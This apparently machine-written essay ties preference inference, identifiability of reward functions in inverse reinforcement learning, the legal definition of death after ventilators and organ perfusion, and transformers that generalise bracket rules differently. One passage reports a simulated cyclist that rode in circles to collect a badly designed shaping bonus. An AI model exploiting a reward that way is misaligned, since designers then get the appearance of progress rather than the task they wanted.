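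Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest, which Mamou also discusses, shows why the description matters. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but leaves the big apple for the host when choosing between the two apples. These choices look inconsistent until we learn that the guest thinks it rude to take the bigger of two apples.

Some decision theorists avoid the question of what is in Mr Smith's mind altogether. They give up on separating his probabilities from his values and work only with the products, which predict all his bets and are enough for many purposes in economics. Yet the products 1 and ½ don't determine what he will pay for the treatment, as the two husbands showed. If Mr Smith had nothing but these products in his head, he couldn't work out a price himself. Nor are they any use to Mrs Smith, whose own decision depends on the probability.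 (The same gap appears when researchers try to infer a machine's reward function from what it does.)

Daniel Hausman, a leading critic of revealed preference theory, argues that choices alone can't reveal preferences, because they also depend on beliefs. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) he uses the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly thinks that Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he would rather die than live with her. Thoma's approach can answer this by describing the options as Romeo sees them, so that the one he rejects is life without Juliet. It is less clear how that answer would help with Mr Smith. To describe the treatment as he sees it, we would need to know how likely he thinks his wife is to survive, and we couldn't learn that from his bets.

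Franz Dietrich and Christian List make a broader case in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016). They treat preferences and beliefs as real in the way that physicists treat electrons as real, rather than as a convenient summary of instrument readings, because electrons explain the readings and predict new ones. Similarly, a man's choices are evidence of what he wants, and what he wants is a further fact that explains his choices. The first husband's belief and values explain his bets and also predict what he will pay for a treatment nobody has offered him yet, which a complete record of his bets can't do.

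This seems the stronger position on the men in the waiting room. Their hopes no longer affect any decision about the operation, but they explain why the same news would delight one man and dismay the other. The position also allows for a real difference between Anna and Paul, since Anna's shame affects how she feels and probably whom she has lunch with. But the comparison with electrons supports believing only in mental states that explain something. If two people differed over Hr and Hm but not in any feeling, thought or remark, Dietrich and List's argument would give us no more reason than Samuelson's to believe in the difference.

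## Reward functions that one environment cannot tell apart

Mr Smith's bets were not enough to work out both what he believed and what he valued. Computer scientists have a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's goal from what it does. The technique is useful when a task is hard to describe but an expert can demonstrate it, as with helicopter aerobatics. Theorems in this field show when two goals that lead to the same behaviour in one environment will do so in another.

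These researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, the kind of model niplav used to restate de Blanc's method. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which leads to a next state s′. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state for every state and action. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

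The dynamics determine what the agent can bring about, so we can model a new tool as a change in the dynamics, where an old action now leads to a different outcome. Two reward functions agree on present options if they have the same optimal policies under the present dynamics.

### The button and the dial

Suppose a robot in a hall must choose once between waiting, which gives a reward of 4, and pressing a button that sends it to room A or room B with equal probability. Reward function R1 gives 10 for arriving in A and 0 for arriving in B, and R2 swaps these two rewards. The expected reward for pressing is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 under both, so a robot with either reward function presses the button.

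The two robots make the same choice, and both value pressing the button at exactly 5, so they would give up the same amount of reward to stop someone removing it. They would also respond the same way to any offer that leaves the odds at fifty-fifty.

Now someone attaches a dial that changes the odds.

| Chance of reaching room A | Value of pressing under R1 | Value of pressing under R2 | Robot with R1 | Robot with R2 |
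|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 7 | waits | presses |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | presses | presses |
| 55% | 5.5 | 4.5 | presses | presses |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | presses | waits |

The robots make the same choice when the chance of reaching A is between 40% and 60%, and they always choose differently outside that range.

As with the fast ship, the disagreement can show before anyone installs the dial. If the dial will be stuck at 90%, the robot with R1 would give up as much as 4 to have it, and the robot with R2 would give up as much as 1 to prevent it. If the robot can instead turn the dial itself, to 90% in favour of either room, both robots would give up as much as 4 to have it, and their behaviour would first differ when one turned the dial towards A and the other towards B.

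### When an ambiguity is harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to describe such cases. Any calculation from a reward function, such as finding its optimal policies in a particular environment, sorts all possible reward functions into its own set of classes. Two reward functions are in the same class if the calculation gives the same result for both.

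One calculation, f, takes a reward function and gives the evidence an observer would see. If the observer sees only the robot's choices at the even button, R1 and R2 are in the same class, and more observations of the same kind will never separate them. Another calculation, g, takes a reward function and gives the result the observer wants to use. The ambiguity in the evidence is harmless if f(R1) = f(R2) always implies g(R1) = g(R2), because any reward function that fits the evidence then gives the right result.

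This makes the decision-relevance criterion exact, but it also shows that the criterion doesn't specify g, which somebody has to choose before applying it. The difference between R1 and R2 doesn't matter if g is "the optimal policies with the even button", but it does if g is "the optimal policies with the dial at 90%". People who disagree about whether two translations are the same goal may simply have chosen g differently.

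When the environment stays the same, most kinds of evidence are enough to find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues point out an exception, a perfectly reliable ranking of outcomes. Suppose a robot's owner always ranks arriving in A above waiting, and waiting above arriving in B. Rewards of 10, 4 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do rewards of 6, 4 and 0. Pressing the even button, which gives equal chances of A and B, is worth 5 in the first case and 3 in the second. Waiting is worth 4 in both, so the ranking doesn't determine whether the robot should press.

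An owner who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does. In a standard model, people make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value, and the odds of picking the better one are e^d to 1, where d is the difference in value. An owner for whom A is worth 10 will pick it over waiting 99.8% of the time, while one for whom it is worth 6 will do so only 88% of the time. The error rate can therefore be used to infer how far apart the outcomes are in value. Skalse and colleagues add that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on an unlimited supply of answers.

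### Two environments that differ slightly

Moving reward from room A to room B without changing the average is an example of what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. This is any change to the reward function that preserves the expected reward of every action in every state under given dynamics. Even an observer who knew exactly how much each action was worth to the robot, now and later, couldn't detect such a change.

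Their Theorem 4.2 applies to any reward function R1, any two sets of dynamics τ1 and τ2, and any function L that assigns a number to each state and action. By the theorem, R1 has an S′-redistribution R2 under τ1 whose expected reward under τ2 is L(s, a) for every state and action where the two sets of dynamics differ.

This is a problem when a machine tries to learn the true goal, R1, in one environment, τ1, and then acts in another, τ2. Nothing the machine could observe about the values of actions under τ1 would rule out R2. Since L can be anything, the machine may learn a reward function that makes the worst action in τ2 look like the best.

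The theorem covers any two environments, however similar. Suppose the dial moves only from 50% to 51%. If the reward is 4,755 for A and −4,745 for B, pressing is still worth 5 at the old setting, but at the new one it is worth 0.51 × 4,755 − 0.49 × 4,745 = 100. If the reward is −5,245 for A and 5,255 for B, pressing is again worth 5 at the old setting but −100 at the new one.

These rewards are absurdly large for a choice that used to be between 4 and 5. If the observer knows that every reward is between 0 and 10, then pressing must be worth between 4.9 and 5.1 at the 51% setting, and the robot should certainly press. With that limit, the choice can't change until the dial has moved by ten percentage points. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that if two environments are nearly the same, the inferred and true rewards will presumably have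 similar optimal policies, but they leave the analysis to later work. In the button example, that guess is safe only if the observer has some idea of how large the rewards can be.

The theorem also doesn't predict which of the possible reward functions a learning program will choose. A program biased toward small numbers would assign a reward of 5 to each room, which fits what it observed at the even button. With the dial at 90%, it would press the button, which is right if the true goal is R1 and wrong if it is R2. Its success would depend on that bias, which has nothing to do with the rooms.

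### Rewards for actions instead of outcomes

The main caveat to Theorem 4.2 is that it relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Many researchers use simpler reward functions that depend only on the current state and the action. Under those functions, "pressing the button in the hall" has a single reward, so there is no reward to move between the rooms.

That makes the theorem inapplicable, but the problem remains. We can reward each robot for its first action in the room it reaches, whatever that action is. One robot gets 10 in A and 0 in B, and the other gets the reverse. The rewards now depend only on states and actions. If we ignore the small effect of the delay, the robots still choose alike at the even button and still disagree when the dial reaches 90%.

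The ambiguity is smaller, though. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use rewards of this simpler kind and build on a result by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch. They assume an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, so it tries every action occasionally and better actions more often. An observer can work out the reward function from this behaviour except for one free number per state. A grid of 100 squares with four actions in each would have 100 free numbers, instead of the 400 that Theorem 4.2 would allow if the outcome of every action changed.

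### A bonus that cancels out

Some differences between reward functions survive any change of dynamics. The best known is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, which researchers call its potential, and change the reward function to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the potentials of a hall, a corridor and a kitchen are 2, 6 and 10. Walking from the hall to the corridor earns a bonus of 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4. Going on to the kitchen earns 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3, which is discounted to 2.7 because it comes one step later, so the total is 6.1.

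The corridor's potential cancels out of that total, since the agent gains 0.9 × 6 on entering and loses 6, discounted by 0.9, on leaving. Only the potentials of the first and last states remain, and the bonus after T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which here is 0.81 × 10 − 2. The first term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. In the long run, every path that starts in the hall therefore has a total bonus of −2, whatever the agent does. Under any dynamics, the bonus changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it can't change which one is best.

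Engineers use potential shaping to speed up learning by rewarding progress, but it is easy to get wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that must reach a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the bicycle can keep gaining reward by going back and forth. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, as potential shaping requires, a round trip gives −2, the same as without the bonus.

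Two translations related in this way can look very different. One might give nothing for being in the kitchen, while the other gives a large reward for going in and takes it back on the way out. The same policies will be optimal under both however the agent's abilities change, provided that the states, actions and discount factor stay the same.

The terms cancel only if the bonuses use the agent's own discount factor. If the agent's γ falls to 0.8 but its bonuses still use 0.9, each state it passes through adds a tenth of that state's potential to the agent's total reward, discounted by the time taken to get there. The agent then has a reason to spend time in the kitchen. Skalse and Abate show that this can lead an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor to infer a reward function with the wrong optimal policies.

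People can also detect potential shaping by comparing options that the agent never chooses between. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, but its owner can say whether a minute that starts in the kitchen is better than one that starts in the hall. Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noisy comparisons between arbitrary stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step, including any shaping. Asking for these comparisons is close to asking Mr Smith to compare imaginary lotteries over his wife's fate. The answers contain information about values that we couldn't infer from any policy, and whether that information is part of the goal again depends on what we want the goal for.

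### Is anything else safe?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that, with the states, actions and discount factor fixed, potential shaping is the only bonus depending on the state, the action and the next state that leaves the optimal policies unchanged for all dynamics and all reward functions. For any other such bonus F, there exist dynamics and a reward function R such that no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R.

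The idea behind the second half is roughly that a bonus not derived from a potential gives different totals for two paths from the same state. One can then design an environment in which the agent must choose between those paths, and a reward function that slightly favours the path with the smaller bonus. Adding the bonus reverses the choice.

To find such an environment, Ng and colleagues had to allow any action to lead from any state to any other. But a robot's designer knows that the robot won't jump from the cellar to the attic, even if they don't know where the walls will be. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, therefore consider only dynamics that stay within a list of possible steps. They prove that potential shaping is still the only bonus that never changes the optimal policies, as long as whenever the agent could move from a state to either of two others,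 the list includes different actions that could take it to each. The agent can then control which of the two it reaches in some version of the environment.

Some condition like this is necessary. A passenger who can't control the train has only one policy, so that policy stays optimal whatever bonus is added. But the condition is mild, and when it holds, limiting "all possible options" to what the laws of nature allow needn't add many new ways for two goals to agree.

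Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies in every environment even if they aren't related by potential shaping. For example, doubling a reward function R amounts to adding a bonus F equal to R itself. This bonus usually doesn't come from a potential, yet 2R and R have the same optimal policies everywhere. The theorem guarantees only that, for any bonus that doesn't come from a potential, there is some reward function, not necessarily R, whose optimal policies change when the bonus is added.

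Scaling isn't the only exception either. Skalse and Abate give a pair of reward functions that rank all policies in the same order under all dynamics, although no combination of shaping and scaling turns one into the other. Both give zero reward except when the agent takes action a₁ in state s₁. The first then gives 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂, and the second gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving. Under any given dynamics, the expected reward for taking a₁ in s₁ is fixed. It may differ between the two functions, but it is positive for both or zero for both. Since nothing else is rewarded, both functions rank policies by how often and how soon they take a₁ in s₁.

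Even these two reward functions could lead to different choices if the agent could choose between dynamics. Suppose the agent will take only one step, starting in s₁, and can first pick one of two machines. In the first machine, a₁ always keeps the agent in s₁, and in the second, a₁ always moves it to s₂. Under the first reward function, the first machine is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.5. The second function reverses these values. Inside either machine, the same action is optimal under both functions.

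Agreement under every set of dynamics is weaker than agreement on all possible options, because choosing the dynamics can itself be an option. Modeling that option would require adding states that record which machine the agent is in, but Skalse and Abate keep the set of states fixed in their comparison.

### Watching the same goal in different places

Changing the dynamics exposes hidden differences, so an observer can do it deliberately. Suppose the robot presses the even button 73% of the time. If the odds of pressing are e^d to 1, where d is how much more pressing is worth than waiting, then d is 1. The observer now turns the dial to 90%, and the robot presses 99.3% of the time, which makes d equal to 5. If waiting is worth w, the rewards for the two rooms must satisfy

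0.5A + 0.5B = w + 1
0.9A + 0.1B = w + 5

The solution is A = w + 6 and B = w − 4. This is R1 when w = 4, and any other w only adds a constant to all three rewards. A robot with R2 would have pressed less than 5% of the time at the second setting. Drèze's solution to Mr Smith's case uses the same idea.

Rolland and colleagues work out when this succeeds in general. If an expert takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), its reward function must have the form

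r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, the sum runs over all next states, and λ measures how much the expert likes to vary its actions. The function v gives the value of each state to the expert. The observer can't see v, and every choice of v gives a reward function that fits the behaviour.

A second expert with the same reward function but different dynamics gives a second formula for the same r, with its own unknown v. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each state and action. The grid of 100 squares has 400 equations and 200 unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward never changes either expert's behaviour. The observer can recover the reward function up to that constant if and only if 199 of the equations are independent. In general, the required number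 is twice the number of states, minus one.

This often holds. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 environments, each with 18 states and random dynamics, and all of them passed the test. A grid environment also passed when the two experts differed only in how often they slipped onto a neighbouring square, and when they differed only in their discount factors.

But the method fails, with any number of experts, if some part of the state changes in the same way whatever the agent does. Economists call such a variable exogenous, and the weather is a typical example. An expert who loves sunshine and one who hates it will act alike if neither can affect the weather and they agree about everything else.

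Often this doesn't matter. In one experiment, wind pushes the agent around a grid, and the agent can't influence the wind. No number of experts revealed the full reward function. After four experts with different winds, though, further experts added nothing, and any reward function that fitted the four gave an optimal policy for any other pattern of wind. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that if an expert in a new environment would reveal nothing new about the reward function, any reward function that fits the existing evidence gives an optimal policy there.

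They also tested a model of a firm that decides how much to invest as its productivity varies randomly. The model has 400 states, so full recovery would need 799 independent conditions, and the experts supplied only 552. The inferred reward function still led to the right decisions when productivity became many times more volatile. The observer could recover the exact reward function when they also knew that it was some combination of output, capital and investment.

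Both successes depend on the variable remaining uncontrollable. If someone gives the sunshine lover a way to clear the clouds, its liking for sunshine will affect what it does, and records of experts who lacked that ability will not have revealed that liking. The theorem applies to a particular new environment, so the observer must be able to describe the new ability before relying on the guarantee.

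The observer must also know the dynamics, the discount factors and how each expert turns rewards into choices, which is a lot to assume when the expert is a person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, for example, that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, while behavioural research suggests they don't. They doubt that anyone will fully remove the ambiguity about rewards or the errors in these models of behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow settings, so they concentrate on measuring how much harm both problems do.

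### When a room turns out to be two rooms

All these theorems compare reward functions over the same states, while an ontological crisis replaces the states. They still apply once the agent has its new ontology, because rival translations both assign values to the new states and we can ask under which dynamics they would disagree. But the theorems don't link either translation to the old goal. Skalse and colleagues note that if two environments have very different reachable states, nothing learned in one guarantees anything about the other, and the result depends mostly on the learning program's biases.

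Suppose the robot's ontology changes in a smaller way. It used to believe that there was only one room beyond the hall, and getting there was worth 5. It then learns that there are two rooms and that the button has always sent it to each of them half the time. Valuing the rooms at 10 and 0 fits the old goal on average, and so does valuing them at 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. Each way of redistributing reward between the next states while keeping the same average is therefore a different translation of the old goal.

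A map like de Blanc's that sends both new rooms to the old one would make each worth 5, so the robot would have no use for the dial. That may be what the robot's designer wanted, but the map assigns the rooms equal value only because the old ontology represented them as one room. A stamp collector who learns to spot forgeries usually stops valuing every stamp at the old average.

Watching the old robot at several settings of the dial would give no evidence about which room it would have preferred if it had known there were two. Since it believed there was only one room, it would have pressed the button just as often at 90% as at 50%. An observer who solved the two equations would find that A and B were worth the same to it. That describes its behaviour correctly, but the robot behaved that way because it didn't know there were two rooms.

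## The definition of death after the ventilator

A robot that learns that what it took for one room is actually two has to work out which room its old goal referred to. Doctors faced a similar question about death when mechanical ventilators spread through hospitals in the 1950s. Until then, heartbeat, breathing and brain function had always stopped within a short time of each other. If the heart fails, the brain gets no blood and dies within minutes. If the brain fails first, breathing stops, the blood runs out of oxygen and then the heart stops. According to *Life and Death with Liberty and Justice*, this close link made the end of any one of the three a generally accurate enough sign of death.

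A ventilator breaks this chain by pushing air into the lungs. The heart makes its own rhythm, so with enough oxygen it can keep beating in a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working. That patient is alive if death is the end of heartbeat and breathing, but dead if death is the loss of brain function.

Surgeons have a particular reason to care which reading of "dead" is right. Medscape's *Does New Heart Transplant Method Challenge Definition of Death?* describes the dead donor rule, under which doctors must declare a patient dead before anyone removes vital organs. In 1940 the rule permitted the same operations on either reading. By 1967, when surgeons began transplanting human hearts, the two readings permitted different operations. In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog recalls that people asked whether the donors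 were already dead or whether taking out the heart had killed them.

The two readings still agree about nearly everybody. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024) reports that doctors use brain function to determine death in less than 0.5% of American deaths. But those patients make especially good donors because their hearts keep the organs supplied with oxygen until surgery.

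### Thirteen people at Harvard

Early in 1968 Henry Beecher persuaded the dean of Harvard Medical School to set up a committee on the definition of death. Its thirteen members published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) that August. They wanted to make irreversible coma "a new criterion for death" for two reasons. First, resuscitation sometimes only partly succeeded, leaving patients with a beating heart but an irreversibly damaged brain, which was a heavy burden on them, their families, hospitals and others waiting for a bed. Second, obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplants.

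Much of the report explains how to recognise the condition. The patient doesn't react even to intense pain, has no reflexes, and makes no effort to breathe when doctors turn the ventilator off for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity helps to confirm the diagnosis. Doctors repeat the tests at least 24 hours later, and they must rule out hypothermia and sedatives, because either can make a working brain look dead.

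The committee told doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, they would be turning off the ventilator of someone who was still alive under a strict application of the law. The patient's condition and everything the doctors do to the body are the same in either order, and the only difference is whether the patient is called alive or dead when the ventilator is turned off.

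The committee thought new statutes would be unnecessary unless doctors seriously disagreed, since courts already left the question to medical experts. Kansas passed one in 1970 anyway, and within a decade about 25 states had statutes, with varying wording. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980) then provided a common text, which both the American Medical Association and the American Bar Association had backed by February 1981. Under the Act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem.

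An "or" always favours whichever reading places death sooner. For the patient on the ventilator that is the brain reading, so what looks like a compromise gave nothing to people who thought a beating heart meant life. They may have minded less because the two readings seemed likely to disagree only briefly. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, explains that the Act rested on the belief that the brain keeps the rest of the body working together, so the body would die soon after the brain did. That belief turned out to be wrong, and some bodies have remained biologically alive for years after a diagnosis of brain death.

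### Restarting the blood

The Act's first test, the loss of circulation and breathing, has also caused problems since. Some patients have an injury they can't survive but keep a little brain function, so they don't meet the second test. If the family agrees to withdraw life support, the heart usually stops after a while. Doctors normally wait five minutes before declaring death, and then surgeons can take the organs. By then, lack of oxygen has begun to damage the organs.

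Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) is a way to limit the damage. After doctors declare the patient dead, surgeons clamp the blood vessels that lead to the brain and connect the body to a pump. The pump sends warm, oxygenated blood through the other organs, and the heart may start beating again.

The Act says "irreversible", but doctors had been declaring death after five minutes without proving that nothing could restart the circulation. It was enough that nobody was going to try. A comment in the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act (20__)* (2023), a draft revision, distinguishes an irreversible loss, which cannot be reversed, from a permanent one, which will not be. This difference had no practical effect for a donor whom everybody left alone, but it does when the pump is used. The pump also separates two things that "circulation" used to cover.

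| | Could anyone restart the circulation? | Will anyone restart it? | Will blood reach the brain again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body the next day | No | No | No |
| A donor after five minutes, left alone | Possibly | No | No |
| The same donor on the pump | Yes | Yes | No, if the clamps hold |

The American College of Physicians objected in 2021, in a statement quoted in Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024). The College argued that if circulation comes back, the finding that it had stopped irreversibly was "apparently inaccurate". It accepted that the donor was dead by the end, but said the surgeons had caused the brain death themselves.

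Changing "irreversible" to "permanent" in the Act wouldn't answer this. In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross points out that calling someone dead by the circulatory test means that nobody will try to re-establish circulation, yet the NRP team does re-establish it. A defender of NRP therefore has to say that death depends on the permanent loss of blood flow to the brain. A directive from the Health Resources and Services Administration (2025), the federal agency in charge of transplants, cites a 2020 proposal by doctors in Britain and Canada for maintaining what they call the permanence principle during NRP. On this view, the clamps are essential because without them the donor's death would not be permanent.

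### The revision that stopped

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the 1980 Act under an earlier name, set up a committee in 2021 to revise it and invited more than 100 outside experts. The June 2023 draft offered two versions. One kept the old tests. The other replaced "irreversible" with "permanent", and the loss of all brain functions with permanent coma, no unaided breathing and no brainstem reflexes.

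That last change would have brought the law closer to what doctors test. The hypothalamus is part of the brain and helps control the release of hormones, so a literal reader of "all functions of the entire brain" might expect doctors to test it. Scientific American reports that no country requires such a test. A patient can therefore meet every bedside criterion for brain death while part of the brain still functions.

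On 22 September 2023 the committee's leaders announced a pause. In an e-mail quoted in *Brain death for organ donation* (2024), they said they hoped that "mid-level principles will become apparent". The Commission feared that people's views about death were too diverse for the states to adopt any one text. Peter Langrock, a Vermont lawyer listed on both the 1980 and 2023 committees, had never wanted a revision. He told a reporter for OPB's *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death* (2024) that the Act was working and that changing it could only make the states' laws less alike.

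Meanwhile surgeons went on using NRP, and some were worried by what they saw. In September 2025 the federal agency told the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, to set up a group on the procedure. Two months later the network issued a safety notice, *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025). The network had verified extremely few reports of blood reaching a donor's brain after the pump started. Possible causes included a failed clamp and blood vessels in unusual places.

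The network's president followed this in May 2026 with OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, which asked surgeons to cut the vessels above the clamps as well, so that any blood that leaks past drains away before it reaches the brain. It also told them not to use paralysing drugs, which could hide an attempt to breathe. If a donor shows signs of life, the team must immediately return the donor to the doctors who were treating them before. On 6 November the network's board approved the first national rules for NRP, which require cutting as well as clamping and take effect on 6 December 2026.

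All these precautions are about the brain. Blood reaching the liver alarms nobody, because the pump is meant to send it there. If someone already declared dead tries to breathe, the declaration no longer counts. So although doctors declare these donors dead by the circulatory test, they treat circulation as important because of what it does for the brain. AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), a statement from the organisations that arrange donations, maintains that the procedure starts only after a patient has died. That claim is true on the brain-centred reading, but Ross denies it.

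Australia is considering the same choice of words. The government has asked the Australian Law Reform Commission to review human tissue laws, including the definition of death. *Reforming Australian human tissue laws*, by the law firm Barry Nilsson, lists the choice between "permanent" and "irreversible" loss of circulation among the issues. The commission's *Review of Human Tissue Laws* gives 25 November 2026 as the deadline for publishing the results.

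### What "dead" meant in 1940

Perhaps people had always meant the loss of brain function when they spoke of death. *Defining Death in Theory and Practice* makes this case well. Doctors used to check whether a patient responded, moved or breathed, whether the pupils reacted to light, and whether the heart was beating. All of these except the heartbeat are direct signs of brain function. A heart can also beat briefly after a beheading, but no one in the crowd would have said that the prisoner was still alive during that time.

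The older legal sources suggest that death was defined by the heart. *Black's Law Dictionary* defined death in 1951 as a total stoppage of the circulation and the functions that depend on it, and a California court ruled in 1950 that death doesn't occur until the heart stops beating and breathing ends. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* accepts that people once took the heart to be the body's central organ. A doctor who checked the pupils in 1900 might have been looking for evidence about the brain, or just for more evidence that the heart had failed.

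The Harvard committee discusses an Arkansas case that seems to settle the question in favour of defining death by the heart. Hugh Smith and his wife Lucy were in a car accident in April 1957. He was dead at the scene, and she lay unconscious in hospital for 17 days before she died. Someone asked the court to treat the deaths as simultaneous, arguing that the couple had lost their "power to will" at the same instant. The court refused to hear the evidence and took it as settled that someone who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead.

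But a patient who breathes unaided has a working brain stem, so if Mrs Smith was breathing unaided, the Act's brain test would also count her as alive. The court rejected the idea that a person dies when consciousness is gone for good. The Act's drafters also rejected it, stating in their note that a persistent vegetative state is not death. This is awkward for anyone who argues that people always meant the brain because they cared about the mind, since that argument implies that Mrs Smith died in the car.

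A second possibility is that the word had no settled meaning for such a patient. In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined learning that there is a cat next door and then seeing the creature grow to a gigantic size, or come back to life after dying. He thought our rules for the word "cat" don't settle whether it would still be one, because nobody made them with such an animal in mind. He called this open texture and distinguished it from the vagueness of a word like "heap", which people hesitate to apply even in ordinary cases. More exact rules can remove vagueness, he argued, but nobody can write rules that cover every strange thing that might happen.

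Two descriptions of the old law, both written around 1980, fit this well. The note to the Act says that courts had looked for an absence of "spontaneous" breathing and heartbeat. *Guidelines for the Determination of Death* (1981) says that on the older view all vital functions had to cease, "whether or not artificially maintained". Under the second description, a ventilated patient without brain function is plainly alive. Under the first, the patient's breathing doesn't count, and one could argue about whether the heartbeat does, since it would stop soon after the ventilator did. Both descriptions fit the cases judges decided before ventilators existed, since none involved such a patient.

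Waismann's warning about exact rules also fits what happened next. The 1980 definition replaced a loose idea with a careful sentence, and the pump then produced a patient whom the sentence doesn't clearly cover. Still, no one in 1968 proposed that people die when their kidneys fail. The concept of death was open, but earlier practice had narrowed it to a few candidates without choosing between them.

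The third answer is that the committee made something new. The committee itself used the word "new", and neither of its reasons was about what death had been. Truog accepts that the committee had found a way to identify patients who would never wake up, but he treats calling them dead as a further step, one he doesn't find entirely intuitive. A shortage of organs is a good reason to want a different criterion, but it isn't evidence of what people meant by the old one. The committee's reasoning shares this weakness with the robot that refitted its map whenever it found a button. The Act's drafters more modestly described the brain test as an extension of the common law, made with "no essential disagreement on policy".

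The second and third answers fit together, and they seem to explain more than the first. The old use of "dead" allowed both readings, so somebody had to choose, and the committee chose partly because of the consequences. That need not make it a bad choice. But it does mean that a surgeon in 1985 could take a beating heart under the same dead donor rule that a surgeon followed in 1940, though nobody had shown that the earlier surgeon would have agreed. One could try to settle this with Peirce's later "would", by asking what the surgeon of 1940 would have said about the ventilated patient. His answer might well depend on whether he first felt the patient's warm hand or saw the brain.

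### Twelve years, and then no agreement

Until the 1950s, leaving open which reading of "death" was correct did no harm, because wills, burials and operations were handled the same way under either. Someone could have raised the question when iron lungs appeared in the late 1920s, but doctors, courts and churches are unlikely to have agreed on an answer without a single patient to examine.

Waiting to choose between readings is safe if people notice when the readings start to disagree about actual cases, can still settle the question then, and do nothing irreversible in the meantime. Doctors noticed the first disagreement quickly because they were treating the patients it concerned, and Pope Pius XII was already discussing such patients in 1957. The second disagreement was easier to miss. The Harvard report mentions bypassing the heart as one way to maintain "life", so the idea behind the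 pump had been published by 1968, yet the Act of 1980 uses "irreversible" without defining it.

The first dispute could also be settled, and it took twelve years to get from the Harvard report to a text that both doctors and lawyers would support. The second attempt failed although everyone knew more. *The Enigma of Brain Death* argues that learning how long a body could live after brain death made the commissioners' disagreement intractable. Thumma and colleagues, who led the committee, add that changing an existing statute involves different hurdles from drafting the first one. They still think the law needs updating and hope the pause will give people time to agree.

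The condition about irreversible acts was not met in either case. Surgeons took hearts before anyone had settled whether the donors were dead, and if the heart reading was right, those donors died on the operating table. Doing nothing wasn't safe either. More than 109,000 Americans are now waiting for an organ, and NPR reports that about 12 people die each day because there aren't enough. The network adopted its new NRP rules as an emergency measure, before the public could comment. Matthew DeCamp, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, called that putting "the cart before the horse", because nobody has yet settled whether the donors are dead.

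## Trained networks that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

Trained neural networks are easier to study than surgeons of 1940, since nobody can now find out what those surgeons would have said about a ventilated patient. Researchers can train hundreds of networks on the same examples, freeze their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and give them all the same unfamiliar case. They can also examine the networks' internals before presenting the case.

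In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training examples. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to close an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and every network correctly sorted at least 99% of new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings such as "())(()", which has three brackets of each kind but breaks the nesting rule. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, and another rejected most of them.

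Single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Deeper ones could learn either rule, depending on the training settings, their random starting weights and the random order of their training examples.

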